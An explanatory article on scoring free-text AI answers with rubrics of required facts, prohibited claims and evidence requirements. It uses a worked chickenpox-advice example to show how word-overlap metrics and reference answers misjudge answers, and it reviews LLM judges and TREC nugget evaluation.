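# Scoring free-text AI outputs against required facts, prohibited claims and evidence requirements

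## What a rubric for free text contains, with a worked example

Rubric grading scores written work against a list of stated criteria. It comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays and exams. AI developers now use it to grade free text from language models, such as health advice and legal memos. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric for language models as a set of criteria that are put into words, related to one another in an explicit structure, split into independent units, and phrased so that different graders can check each unit and reach the same result.

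Much AI output can be scored without a rubric. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a question about a company's third-quarter revenue, where an exact match with the known figure is enough. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built on bug reports from public Python projects, counts a fix as a success only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Answers to mathematics problems can likewise be checked against known solutions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how researchers who train models by rewarding good outputs turned to rubrics once they wanted to reward work that is not simply right or wrong.

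Free text is harder to score because it has no single correct form. A parent's question about a sick child has hundreds of acceptable answers, and two of them may share hardly a word. A dangerous answer can also differ from a good one by one word. Programs that match strings of text take little compute, but *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes them as brittle when the phrasing or formatting changes.

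An *answer* is the text being graded, whatever its length. A *reference answer*, also called a golden answer, is one exemplary text that a grader compares other answers with. A *rubric* is the list of criteria for answers to one prompt. Each *criterion* is one line of that list and carries a *weight*, which is a number of points. The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives each criterion a concrete condition, a point value and a topic tag. Points are positive for content the answer must include and negative for content it must avoid.

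A holistic rubric gives one overall score, while an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately. What Chen and colleagues call an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements, so the judge decides whether something is present, not how much of it there is. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, give three reasons for scoring criteria separately. The judge's general impression is less likely to affect every verdict, a developer can measure which criteria judges apply unreliably, and the developer can see from the verdicts what the system got wrong. Yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt are now common in benchmarks; Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, use 791 of them to grade responses to 70 spreadsheet requests.

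### Three kinds of criterion

A *required fact* is something the answer must convey, in any wording, to earn credit. A *prohibited claim* lowers the answer's score, or fails the answer outright, if the answer asserts it. An *evidence requirement* is met only if a claim comes with a source, calculation or record that supports it.

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, has real examples of required facts and prohibited claims. One criterion gives 7 points to an answer that "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". Another takes away 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used these rubrics to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria that applied, about 30% described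 content to avoid.

The same study shows why evidence needs its own criteria. Agnoli and colleagues also used a classifier to compare each cited statement with the pages Google cited for it. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the cited pages. Across the whole sample, an overview's agreement with its sources was unrelated to its accuracy under the physicians' rubrics. The classifier agreed with human coders on only 81% of a sample of statements, and errors at that rate would weaken any measured relation, so the true one may be somewhat stronger. Still, a grader who has checked either an answer's facts or its citations has learned little about the other.

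Anthropic's guide recommends a similar division for AI agents that do research. Coverage checks list the key facts a good answer must include, and groundedness checks test whether the retrieved sources support the claims. The guide also recommends checking that the sources are authoritative and not merely the first ones the agent found.

### Asking which answer is better

A judge can also skip the criteria and pick the better of two answers. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. Dev and colleagues point out that this approach needs a second answer, which is not always available.

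A preference between two answers records less than the rubric results for each. If a judge applies the same rubric to both answers, adding up the points gives each a score, and the higher score gives a preference. But the preference alone does not show which criteria either answer met. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for training, where the developer wants to reward particular things an answer did, but it applies equally to anyone who has to explain a grade.

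One strong result does favour pairwise comparison over rubric scoring. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three quality levels by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the answers, scoring them against expert rubrics on some tasks and choosing between pairs on others. Pairwise choices recovered the intended order much better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The gap was smaller for individual judgments. The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing was also quicker, at a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

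Some of that advantage probably comes from length. The better answers tended to be longer, and when Yang and colleagues reversed which answer in a pair was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. Length may be part of quality in legal work, so this need not all be bias. The rubrics also had few differences to detect, because about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties when Yang and colleagues compared the levels one criterion at a time. Nagl (2026) adds in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, that the instructions raised or lowered every aspect of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics detect that kind of difference.

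Nagl concludes that comparing answers suits leaderboards better than exams. A preference ranks an answer against others but doesn't identify what is wrong with it, and the ranking depends on which other answers are included. Comparison is also a problem for safety-critical advice, because one answer still wins when both recommend a dangerous drug.

### Measuring agreement

Whichever method they choose, researchers have to show that the judge can be trusted, and two statistics turn up again and again. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two judges agree on individual verdicts after removing the agreement expected by chance:

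kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters most when nearly all verdicts are the same. Suppose two judges each mark a criterion as met in 90 of 100 answers. If they assigned those verdicts at random, they would still agree on about 82 answers (81 where both say "met" and one where both say "not met"). If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge the output of AI research tools against 931 criteria. The models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.53.

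*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. Four systems make six pairs, so if two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring systems, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

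A judge can do well at ranking models but less well at scoring single criteria. For LexRubric, a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, Nagl's review lists a kappa of 0.59 on single criteria but a tau of 0.80 on the ranking of models, so about nine in ten pairs of models came out in the same order. Errors on single criteria can cancel out when a benchmark averages over many answers, but not for someone who reads only one answer.

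### The chickenpox example

This example and its weights are invented, but the medical content follows current public guidance. A parent asks, "My seven-year-old has chickenpox and a fever. What can I give her?" The rubric has seven criteria, each labeled R for a required fact, E for an evidence requirement or P for a prohibited claim.

| Criterion | Weight | The answer… |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | +10 | says that paracetamol is suitable |
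| R2 | +8 | says not to give aspirin |
| R3 | +5 | says to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises it |
| R4 | +5 | names at least two signs that call for urgent help |
| E1 | +4 | supports its dosing statement with a cited health-authority page |
| P1 | −10 | recommends aspirin |
| P2 | −4 | says that antibiotics cure chickenpox |

R1 to R4 follow *Symptoms of chickenpox*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS recommends paracetamol for pain and discomfort, rules out aspirin for children under 16, and lists the signs that call for urgent advice, including breathlessness, dehydration and red, hot or painful skin around the blisters. P1 carries a heavy penalty because, according to *How to Treat Chickenpox*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), aspirin in children with chickenpox is associated with Reye's syndrome, a disease of the liver and brain that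 can kill. The CDC recommends paracetamol, under its American name acetaminophen, for the fever.

Guidance on ibuprofen is less uniform. The NHS warns that it may cause serious skin infections and allows it only on a doctor's instructions, which is the rule used in R3. The CDC passes on advice from American paediatricians to avoid it "if possible". The Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne, in *Chickenpox*, tells parents not to give it. The rubric's author would have to decide whether an answer that followed this stricter advice earns R3's 5 points. It should, because a parent who follows it avoids the drug. The hospital's page is also the basis for P2, since it states that antibiotics will not cure chickenpox, a viral infection.

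The NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* gives the dose for ages six and seven as 5 ml of the 250 mg/5 ml liquid, up to four times a day, with at least four hours between doses. *Paracetamol* (2011), a notice on the British government's website, gives the same amount for a child of seven. E1 does not require a particular page, so an answer could cite either.

A reference answer that meets every R and E criterion takes about fifty words:

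> Paracetamol is suitable. The NHS page on paracetamol for children gives the dose for her age as 5 ml of 250 mg/5 ml liquid, up to four times a day, at least four hours apart. You should not give aspirin. Avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises it. Get urgent help for breathlessness or hot, painful skin around the blisters.

In rubric grading, other answers no longer have to resemble this text. Instead, it serves as a known good output, which Anthropic's guide recommends having for any test. If it passes every check, that proves the task is possible and the checks work.

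Answer A gives the same advice in other words and cites nothing:

> Children's acetaminophen, sold as Calpol, will help bring her temperature down. The dose is one 5 ml spoonful of the six-plus syrup, with doses at least four hours apart and no more than four in a day. Don't give her aspirin, and don't give her ibuprofen unless your GP has okayed it. Ring 111 straight away if she is struggling to breathe or hardly peeing.

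Answer B is the reference answer with one word missing, the "not" before "give aspirin":

> Paracetamol is suitable. For her age, the NHS page on paracetamol for children gives 5 ml of 250 mg/5 ml liquid, up to four times a day, at least four hours apart. You should give aspirin. Avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises it. Get urgent help for breathlessness or hot, painful skin around the blisters.

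Answer C is safe but thin:

> She can have paracetamol. The NHS page on paracetamol for children puts the dose for a seven-year-old at 5 ml of the 250 mg/5 ml liquid, up to four times a day, with at least four hours between doses.

A careful judge who takes the criteria one by one would reach these verdicts:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 paracetamol | met | met | met |
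| R2 no aspirin | met | not met | not met |
| R3 ibuprofen | met | met | not met |
| R4 urgent signs | met | met | not met |
| E1 source for dose | not met | met | met |
| P1 recommends aspirin | no | yes | no |
| P2 antibiotics cure | no | no | no |

Answer A meets R4 even though its warning signs differ from those in the reference answer, because R4 requires any two signs. It fails E1 although its dose is correct. R2 and P1 both concern aspirin, but an answer can fail R2 without triggering P1. Answer C does this because it never mentions the drug. Answer B fails R2 and triggers P1 with a single sentence, and a parent who followed it would give a sick child a drug that could kill her.

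## Why comparison with one reference answer misjudges good and bad answers

A program can grade the three chickenpox answers without a rubric by measuring how much of the reference answer's wording each one repeats. Researchers graded question-answering systems this way for years, and some still do. This method ranks the worst of the three answers first and the best last.

### Exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L

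*Exact match* scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Before comparing the texts, the program removes differences that should not count, usually by lowercasing both texts, deleting punctuation and articles, and collapsing extra spaces (*On the Tip of the Tongue*, 2026).

*Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. A token here is simply a word or a number. The program counts the tokens that both texts contain, in any order:

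precision = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the answer

recall = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Token F1 is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the answer and the reference. If there are several references, the answer gets its highest F1 against any of them.

*ROUGE-L* also takes account of order. It replaces the shared tokens with the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its balanced form:

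ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS ÷ (tokens in the answer + tokens in the reference)

The chickenpox reference has 54 tokens after the usual clean-up, which turns "mg/5" into a single token. All three answers score 0 on exact match. Their other scores are:

| Answer | Tokens | Shared | Token F1 | LCS | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, other words) | 62 | 22 | 0.38 | 15 | 0.26 |
| B (recommends aspirin) | 51 | 51 | 0.97 | 48 | 0.91 |
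| C (safe but thin) | 34 | 25 | 0.57 | 25 | 0.57 |

Every token of Answer B occurs in the reference. B lacks only "not" and, because its dosing sentence is worded slightly differently, "dose" and "as". Omitting "not" makes the answer dangerous, but restoring it would raise the F1 only from 0.97 to 0.98. Some programs also delete very common words before comparing, and many lists of such words include "not", in which case the omission doesn't affect the score.

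Answer A conveys all four required facts but ranks last because it uses "acetaminophen" and "GP" where the reference uses "paracetamol" and "doctor". Answer C leaves out most of the advice but ranks above A because its dosing sentence follows the reference closely.

The same thing happens with real answers. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 23,000 human judgments on answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For a question about two classes of computational problems, the reference was "NP is not equal to co-NP". A system answered "P is not equal to NP", which is a different claim, and scored an F1 of 0.84. The answer "Napoleon" scored 0 against the reference "Napoleon's", as did "0.5–1.4 m" against "50–140 cm".

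The raters judged 55% of the answers that did not exactly match the reference to be equivalent to it. Equivalent answers were common at every level of F1 above zero, so an F1 of 0.6 does not mean that an answer is twice as correct as one with 0.3.

Bulian and colleagues also give graders a better definition of equivalence. An answer is equivalent if it could replace the reference, with at least as much relevant information and nothing misleading or excessive added. An answer that improves on the reference passes this test. Token F1 can't distinguish a useful extra sentence from padding, because both lower precision. Equivalence also depends on the question. If the question asks which teachers are retiring, "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers".

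### How human judgment changed a ranking

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) found that exact match rejects a larger share of correct answers from some systems than from others, which can change how the systems rank. The paper tested 12 systems on 301 questions drawn at random from NQ-Open, a benchmark of short factual questions with lists of accepted answers. Ten of the systems looked up passages in Wikipedia. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, that answered from memory, one with no examples in its prompt (zero-shot) and one with 64 sample questions and answers (few-shot).

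Two of the researchers judged the 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system produced them. They could search the web for evidence, and a third person settled the 202 cases where they disagreed.

Every system scored higher under human judgment than under exact match, by 24 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely. Zero-shot InstructGPT rose from 12.6% to 71.4%, and few-shot InstructGPT from 33.9% to 75.8%. DPR, an older system that copies its answers word for word from Wikipedia, rose only from 45.9% to 58.8%.

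Exact match ranked a retrieval system called EMDR² first and the two versions of InstructGPT at the bottom. Human judges ranked few-shot InstructGPT first and zero-shot InstructGPT joint fourth. Kendall's tau between the exact-match and human rankings was only 0.23, which means they agreed on the order of roughly six pairs of systems in ten, compared with five by chance. For token F1, tau was 0.37. Both measures favored systems that gave short answers like those in the reference list, at a time when language models were starting to answer in sentences.

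Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected:

| Reason for the mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Two forms of a name | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Synonyms | "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" |
| A more elaborate answer | "Typically, no" and "not required in all jurisdictions" |
| The answer sits inside a sentence | "1995" and "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" |
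| A few words more or fewer | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
| Punctuation | "s-block" and "s block" |
| Numbers that agree approximately | "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" |
| A different level of detail | "1960" and "July 4, 1960", for the 50th star on the US flag |
| An incomplete list | the US Postal Service, absent from the accepted examples of a government monopoly |
| An ambiguous question | two air dates for the "next episode" of a series |
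| A wrong reference | "K'iche" as Mexico's largest ethnic group, instead of "Mestizos" |

Half of the rejected answers (50.3%) had the same meaning as the reference in different words. Questions that ask for a list or an example accounted for 20.6%, and differences in the level of detail for 15.0%. In about 14% of cases, the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. Better matching software helps with different wording, but it can't correct a wrong reference. The automatic judges that Kamalloo and colleagues tried did hardly better than exact match on the last group.

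### Long answers

Most of those answers were a few words long. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, examined answers of a paragraph or more to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They built a system that led the public leaderboard and then checked what its ROUGE-L score was worth by scoring texts that nobody would accept as answers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the results on the validation questions were:

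| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, a published system | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, a published system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The new system | 24.4 |
| The human answer closest to another human answer | 26.2 |

When answers were scored by comparison with a reference answer, copying out the question scored higher than two published systems. The new system scored higher than the longest human answer, although people who compared the two preferred the human answer in 68% of cases and the system's in only 14%. Reddit users can read earlier replies and may avoid repeating them, which would lower the overlap between human answers but doesn't explain why copying the question scores so well.

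Other automatic metrics were no better. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked experts in seven fields to choose between long answers. None of 12 metrics reliably predicted the experts' choices.

### Overlap metrics in recent benchmarks

The problem persists with newer models. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. With three different answer prompts, the model got token F1 scores of 18.7, 36.1 and 52.9 out of 100, the highest with the prompt that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the entire difference to verbosity, although a prompt can also change what a model gets right. If the reference is "Sweden", the answer "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40, or 0.50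 if the scoring program drops the article.

The strongest recent evidence for overlap metrics comes from German law. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared several metrics with the scores of a model that graded exam solutions on ten dimensions. ROUGE correlated with those scores at 0.69. METEOR, another word-based metric, correlated at about 0.72 with human reviewers' average grade, although on only 45 solutions. German law students must write in a fixed four-step form and cite statutes, so good solutions share a lot of phrasing.

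Names have a similar effect. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about local knowledge, word-overlap metrics correlated with human judgment at more than 0.85 when used to rank systems on text questions, probably because so many answers contained names. By contrast, *MobQA* (2025) found correlations of −0.15 to 0.18 between ROUGE-L and human ratings on free-form questions about people's movements.

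Overlap scores can also be good enough for comparing two conditions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured how much accuracy systems lose when users spread a request over several turns. With the conversation history included, the average loss was 4.1 points under token F1 and 3.8 under a model judge. If the answers in both conditions have similar styles, F1's error is about the same for both and mostly cancels out.

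### Adding references and patterns

Adding more reference answers works for short answers with a few common variants. Bulian and colleagues found that token F1 estimated human judgment better as the number of references grew. Longer answers have too many variants to list. An answer with five statements, each with ten acceptable wordings, has 100,000 acceptable forms even if the statements stay in the same order. Krishna and colleagues had about 12 human answers per question, and ROUGE-L still could not separate good answers from bad.

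Adding references also doesn't lower the scores of dangerous answers. Each answer receives its highest score against any reference, so a new reference can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. Answer B would keep its 0.97 however many good answers the developer collected.

A regular expression is a pattern that matches many strings at once, such as a date with or without the month. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this fix on 444 questions from a 2002 contest whose accepted answers are written as such patterns. Scoring with the patterns ranked seven of their systems in the same order as human judges did, except that the two versions of InstructGPT swapped places. But it underestimated accuracy by 9.9 percentage points on average. Because of this underestimate, a hand-built system from 2002 appeared to beat every modern one, although the human judges put both versions of InstructGPT slightly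 ahead of it.

Patterns work less well for advice. A pattern that requires "not", "don't" or "avoid" shortly before "aspirin" would accept Answer A and reject Answer B. It would also reject "aspirin is dangerous for her" and accept "there is no reason not to give aspirin".

### Comparing meanings with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore, a widely used metric, compares two texts using the embeddings of their words. In principle, it should therefore treat "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" as a close match.

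Embeddings have often done no better than counting words. In *BenGER*, similarity between whole-text embeddings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.28 and BERTScore at 0.48, both well below ROUGE. For summaries of legal texts, Nagl's review lists correlations with experts' scores of 0.13 to 0.21 for ROUGE and 0.07 for BERTScore. BERTScore did far better at ranking whole systems, and on the larger set of German exams its ranking was closer to the judge's than any other metric's.

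*JUDGEBERT* (2025) compared metrics with human ratings of how well a reworded legal sentence kept its meaning, and BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82% of cases. This leniency is a worry when scoring a single answer. A sentence and its negation have the same subject and nearly the same words, so a metric that is too lenient with small changes can't be relied on to reject Answer B.

A network trained to recognize equivalent answers does better. Bulian and colleagues trained one, called BEM, on their judgments. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, BEM's ranking of the 12 systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.70 with the human ranking.

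### Giving the reference to a language model

The fix that has improved most is to show a language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask whether they match. In 2023, InstructGPT as a judge already produced good rankings, with a tau of 0.75 with human rankings. It was much worse at catching false statements in long answers. Kamalloo and colleagues found content that no source supported in 47 of the 86 zero-shot InstructGPT answers that people had marked wrong. A typical one named Jack Nicholson, in convincing detail, as the best actor winner at the 1975 Oscars, but he won in 1976. InstructGPT accepted 30 of these 47 answers, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

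Judges have become far more accurate since then, at least where the question has one correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models grade free-form answers to mathematics problems, then compared the grades with a program's check of the same answers. On a scale of agreement like Cohen's kappa, DeepSeek v3 scored 0.98 with the reference answer and only 0.72 without it. A model with just 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. Comparing an answer with a known solution is evidently much easier than solving the problem again.

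The method also works for lists of facts. In *ListQA* (2026), a model with a reference list agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 list items, more often than a ROUGE cut-off did. A reference also makes verdicts more consistent. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), judges graded the same numerical answers twice. Their two verdicts matched 99.7% of the time when they had the correct value and the permitted tolerance, and 97.3% of the time when they had neither.

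A model that compares answers with the reference still makes errors, but it tends to accept wrong answers, whereas exact match tends to reject correct ones. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crowded images, accepts exact matches and has a model judge all other answers against the reference. When people checked 1,800 of its verdicts, they disagreed with 64, and in 61 of those the automatic procedure had accepted a wrong answer.

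A current model should easily detect that Answer B contradicts the reference on aspirin. Answer A is harder to judge because it gives the same advice about drugs as the reference but a different second warning sign and no source for the dose. Whether it passes would depend on how strict the judge is, and the developer could not tell from a single verdict which difference decided the result.

Comparing an answer with the reference one statement at a time avoids some of this. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, corrupted each of 100 reference answers in four steps, changing more dates, names and other facts each time. A good metric should give a lower score at every step. When the model Llama 3.3 scored each answer as a whole, the rank correlation (tau) between its scores and the amount of corruption was −0.86, where −1 would be perfect. When Llama only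 split the texts into statements and a small classifier compared these with the reference, tau was −0.94. Other models showed a similar gap. These models were fairly weak by today's standards, so stronger ones might narrow the gap.

### Omissions and optional choices in a reference

These repairs all help a program recognize what the reference contains, but they don't add anything its author left out. The chickenpox reference never mentions antibiotics, but an answer that repeated it in full and added "Antibiotics will cure it" would have a token F1 of 0.96. A statement-by-statement comparison would show that the extra claim has no counterpart in the reference, but it would show the same for harmless advice to drink plenty of water.

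A reference answer also turns its author's free choices into requirements. This one doesn't show that other warning signs would be acceptable, or that a different health authority's page would be an equally good source.

Even experts often prefer a model's answer to a human one. When Xu and colleagues asked experts to choose between a popular human answer from Reddit and one from an early GPT-3 model, they chose the model's answer 61.8% of the time overall, but only 24.4% of the time in history. In response to a question about why men go bald on top, the human author gave one theory about hormones. An expert preferred the model's answer because it covered more causes, but noted that both answers missed genetics. A grader using the human answer as the reference would have marked the better answer down for its additional content and would not have noticed that genetics was missing.

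In law, a reference solution follows one line of argument, though others may be equally defensible. Nagl and colleagues gave their automated judge a reference solution for every case. The judge's remaining disagreements with human graders were mostly about presentation and about results that the writer had reached through different reasoning.

### Where exact match is the right test

Exact match is still the best choice where there is only one correct output and the question determines its form. Examples are a product code, a category from a fixed list, a date in a prescribed format or a whole number in a stated unit. A program that checks for an exact match costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time, and a wrong answer can't pass by being fluent. For measured quantities, the program can instead check that the answer is within a stated tolerance. Chandak and colleagues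 state that string matching is sufficient if the set of correct responses has one member. Mathematics is an intermediate case because one value can be written in many forms, but the rules of algebra can often establish that two of them are equal.

Comparing an answer's words with those of a reference answer works fairly well for short names. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), token F1, which measures word overlap, did almost as well as a language model at deciding whether two answers meant the same thing when the answers were names. It did much worse on free sentences.

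If the question is clear and the reference is correct, exact match also never accepts a wrong answer, so only the answers it rejects need a second check. This is why the two-step procedure in *VisualNeedle* is sensible. In a longer answer, a program can sometimes extract the part that has a fixed form and check only that. *BALSAM* (2025), a set of Arabic benchmarks, found that extracting the answer from the surrounding text before matching generally brought the metrics closer to human judgment. In the chickenpox case, a program could extract "5 ml" and check the number, provided it also checked the strength of the liquid.

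A reference answer remains useful even where matching fails, because a rubric writer can break it into statements. Each statement is a candidate for a required fact (a "nugget" in information retrieval), and the writer can decide whether it is essential, optional or one of several acceptable alternatives. According to Nagl's review, a model solution does not specify which steps earn which points, which alternatives are equally good or which errors are most serious. The review also cites an experiment with German law exams in which GPT-5 agreed better with human graders when it had the grading scheme than when it had the sample solution, and best when it had both. With GPT-5.1, the same additions lowered agreement.

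## Required facts: listing them and checking that an answer conveys them

Grading an answer against a list of facts is a method more than twenty years old. It comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests search systems on shared tasks. According to NIST's *Proceedings*, the 2003 question-answering track included definition questions as well as factual questions and requests for lists. An answer to a definition question such as "Who is Colin Powell?" can be partly good, so NIST needed a way to give partial credit.

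### Nuggets and pyramids

*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot with 25 questions and eight systems. For each question, a NIST assessor read every system's response and a definition written by the question's author, then listed "information nuggets". A nugget was a fact that the assessor could judge to be either present in a response or absent from it. The assessor marked a nugget as *vital* if a definition could not be good without it. Later TREC papers call the others *okay*. The assessor then noted which nuggets each response contained.

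The list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" had six nuggets. His acting, his accident and his treatment were vital. His campaigning on spinal cord injuries, his campaigning for embryo research and his autobiography were not. One response covered the acting, the accident and the spinal cord campaign, so it had two of the three vital nuggets and a recall of 0.67:

recall = vital nuggets in the answer ÷ vital nuggets on the list

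Recall alone rewards padding, since a system that returned the entire document collection would score 1. Measuring precision would require counting all the facts in a response, listed or not, which assessors found unworkable. Voorhees, for example, asks how many facts are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". The pilot used length instead, allowing 100 characters for each nugget in a response, vital or okay, and deducting points from responses that exceeded their total allowance.

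Two assessors drew up separate lists of facts for every question. Voorhees found that switching from one assessor's lists to the other's changed the systems' average scores but barely changed their ranking. Only two systems, whose scores were nearly equal, swapped places, so the Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.93.

The division of nuggets into vital and okay was less stable. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that 51 of the 189 definition questions from 2003 to 2005 had only one or two vital nuggets. If a question has one vital nugget, recall can only be 0 or 1, and an assessor who relabels that nugget changes every system's result.

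The *Pyramid method*, which Nenkova and Passonneau published in 2004 for grading summaries, weights each fact by a count instead of one person's label. Several people summarize the same documents, and a fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example about the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. All four human summaries conveyed that two Libyans were officially accused, although one used "accused" and the others used "indicted", so this fact has a weight of 4. Three summaries gave the year of the indictment, so that fact has a weight of 3.

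TREC adopted a version of this idea for nuggets. Dang and Lin's *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* found, using data from 2006, that combining several assessors' judgments of nugget importance made the scores more stable.

The number of people who mention a fact is not always a good guide to how much it matters. If ten doctors answered the chickenpox question, all ten might mention paracetamol and only six might warn against aspirin. The warning would then get 60% of the weight of the paracetamol advice, even though aspirin could kill the child.

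### Cutting facts to size

A required fact should be a full statement that an answer can either convey or contradict, rather than a label. The entries on the Reeve list were labels such as "accident" and "treatment/therapy", which worked because the assessor who wrote them also did the marking. Another judge could easily misapply them. If R2 in the chickenpox rubric were just "aspirin", Answer B would meet it by recommending the drug.

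It should also be the right size. These drafts for the chickenpox rubric are not:

| Draft | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gives good advice about medicines | Too broad. One judge may pass Answer C for recommending paracetamol, and another may fail it for leaving out aspirin. | R1, R2 and R3 |
| Says to give paracetamol and to avoid aspirin and ibuprofen | Bundled. Answer C conveys one part of three, so neither "met" nor "not met" describes it. | One criterion for each drug |
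| Four criteria for the dose: 5 ml; 250 mg/5 ml liquid; up to four times a day; at least four hours apart | Too fine. One sentence about dosing produces as many verdicts as R1 to R4 together. | One criterion for amount and strength, and one for timing |

A criterion is usually worth splitting if a reader would benefit from one part without the other. For example, it helps a parent to know that paracetamol is suitable even if the answer leaves out the advice on aspirin, so that advice can have its own criterion. But a parent told to give "5 ml" can't measure out a safe dose without knowing the strength of the liquid, so the volume and strength belong in one criterion.

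Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, instruct the language model that drafts their criteria to follow similar rules. Each criterion must test one indivisible idea and begin with a verb that a judge can check, such as "state", "identify" or "warn". The rules forbid "explain", "describe" and "discuss" because they leave the judge to decide how much explanation is enough. For example, "Explains the danger of aspirin" would become "States that aspirin is associated with Reye's syndrome in children with chickenpox". Every criterion must make sense on its own, without phrases such as "from the list above", and must give exact numbers, names or dates where they apply.

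### Writing acceptable variation into a criterion

Even a fact of the right size can have several correct forms, some of which differ in content as well as wording. Mayfield and colleagues therefore write each nugget as a question with a list of accepted answers. If an event happened on 26 June and "June" is precise enough for the reader, the list should include both "June" and "26 June". A judge given only "June" could not tell that "26 June" is correct and "12 June" is wrong.

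Their longer example is a report for a Hollywood journalist on how *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* competed to be the highest-grossing film. One nugget is the date when *Avatar* retook the lead. The accepted answers are "2021", "March 2021", "March 13, 2021" and a phrase that places it two years after *Endgame* took the lead. Both July 20 and July 21, 2019 are accepted as the date when *Endgame* took the lead, because different documents give different days. Such lists are practical because a single fact, unlike a whole paragraph, has only a few variants.

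Writing nuggets as questions also keeps a response from having to state the same fact twice, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose program *DoGMaTiQ* writes such nuggets automatically. One document may give the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 meters. A list of statements could easily include both, and a response would then need both to get full credit. In the question form, they are two accepted answers to one question. Each question also has a rule for combining its answers. "OR" means any one is enough, and "AND" means the response must give them all.

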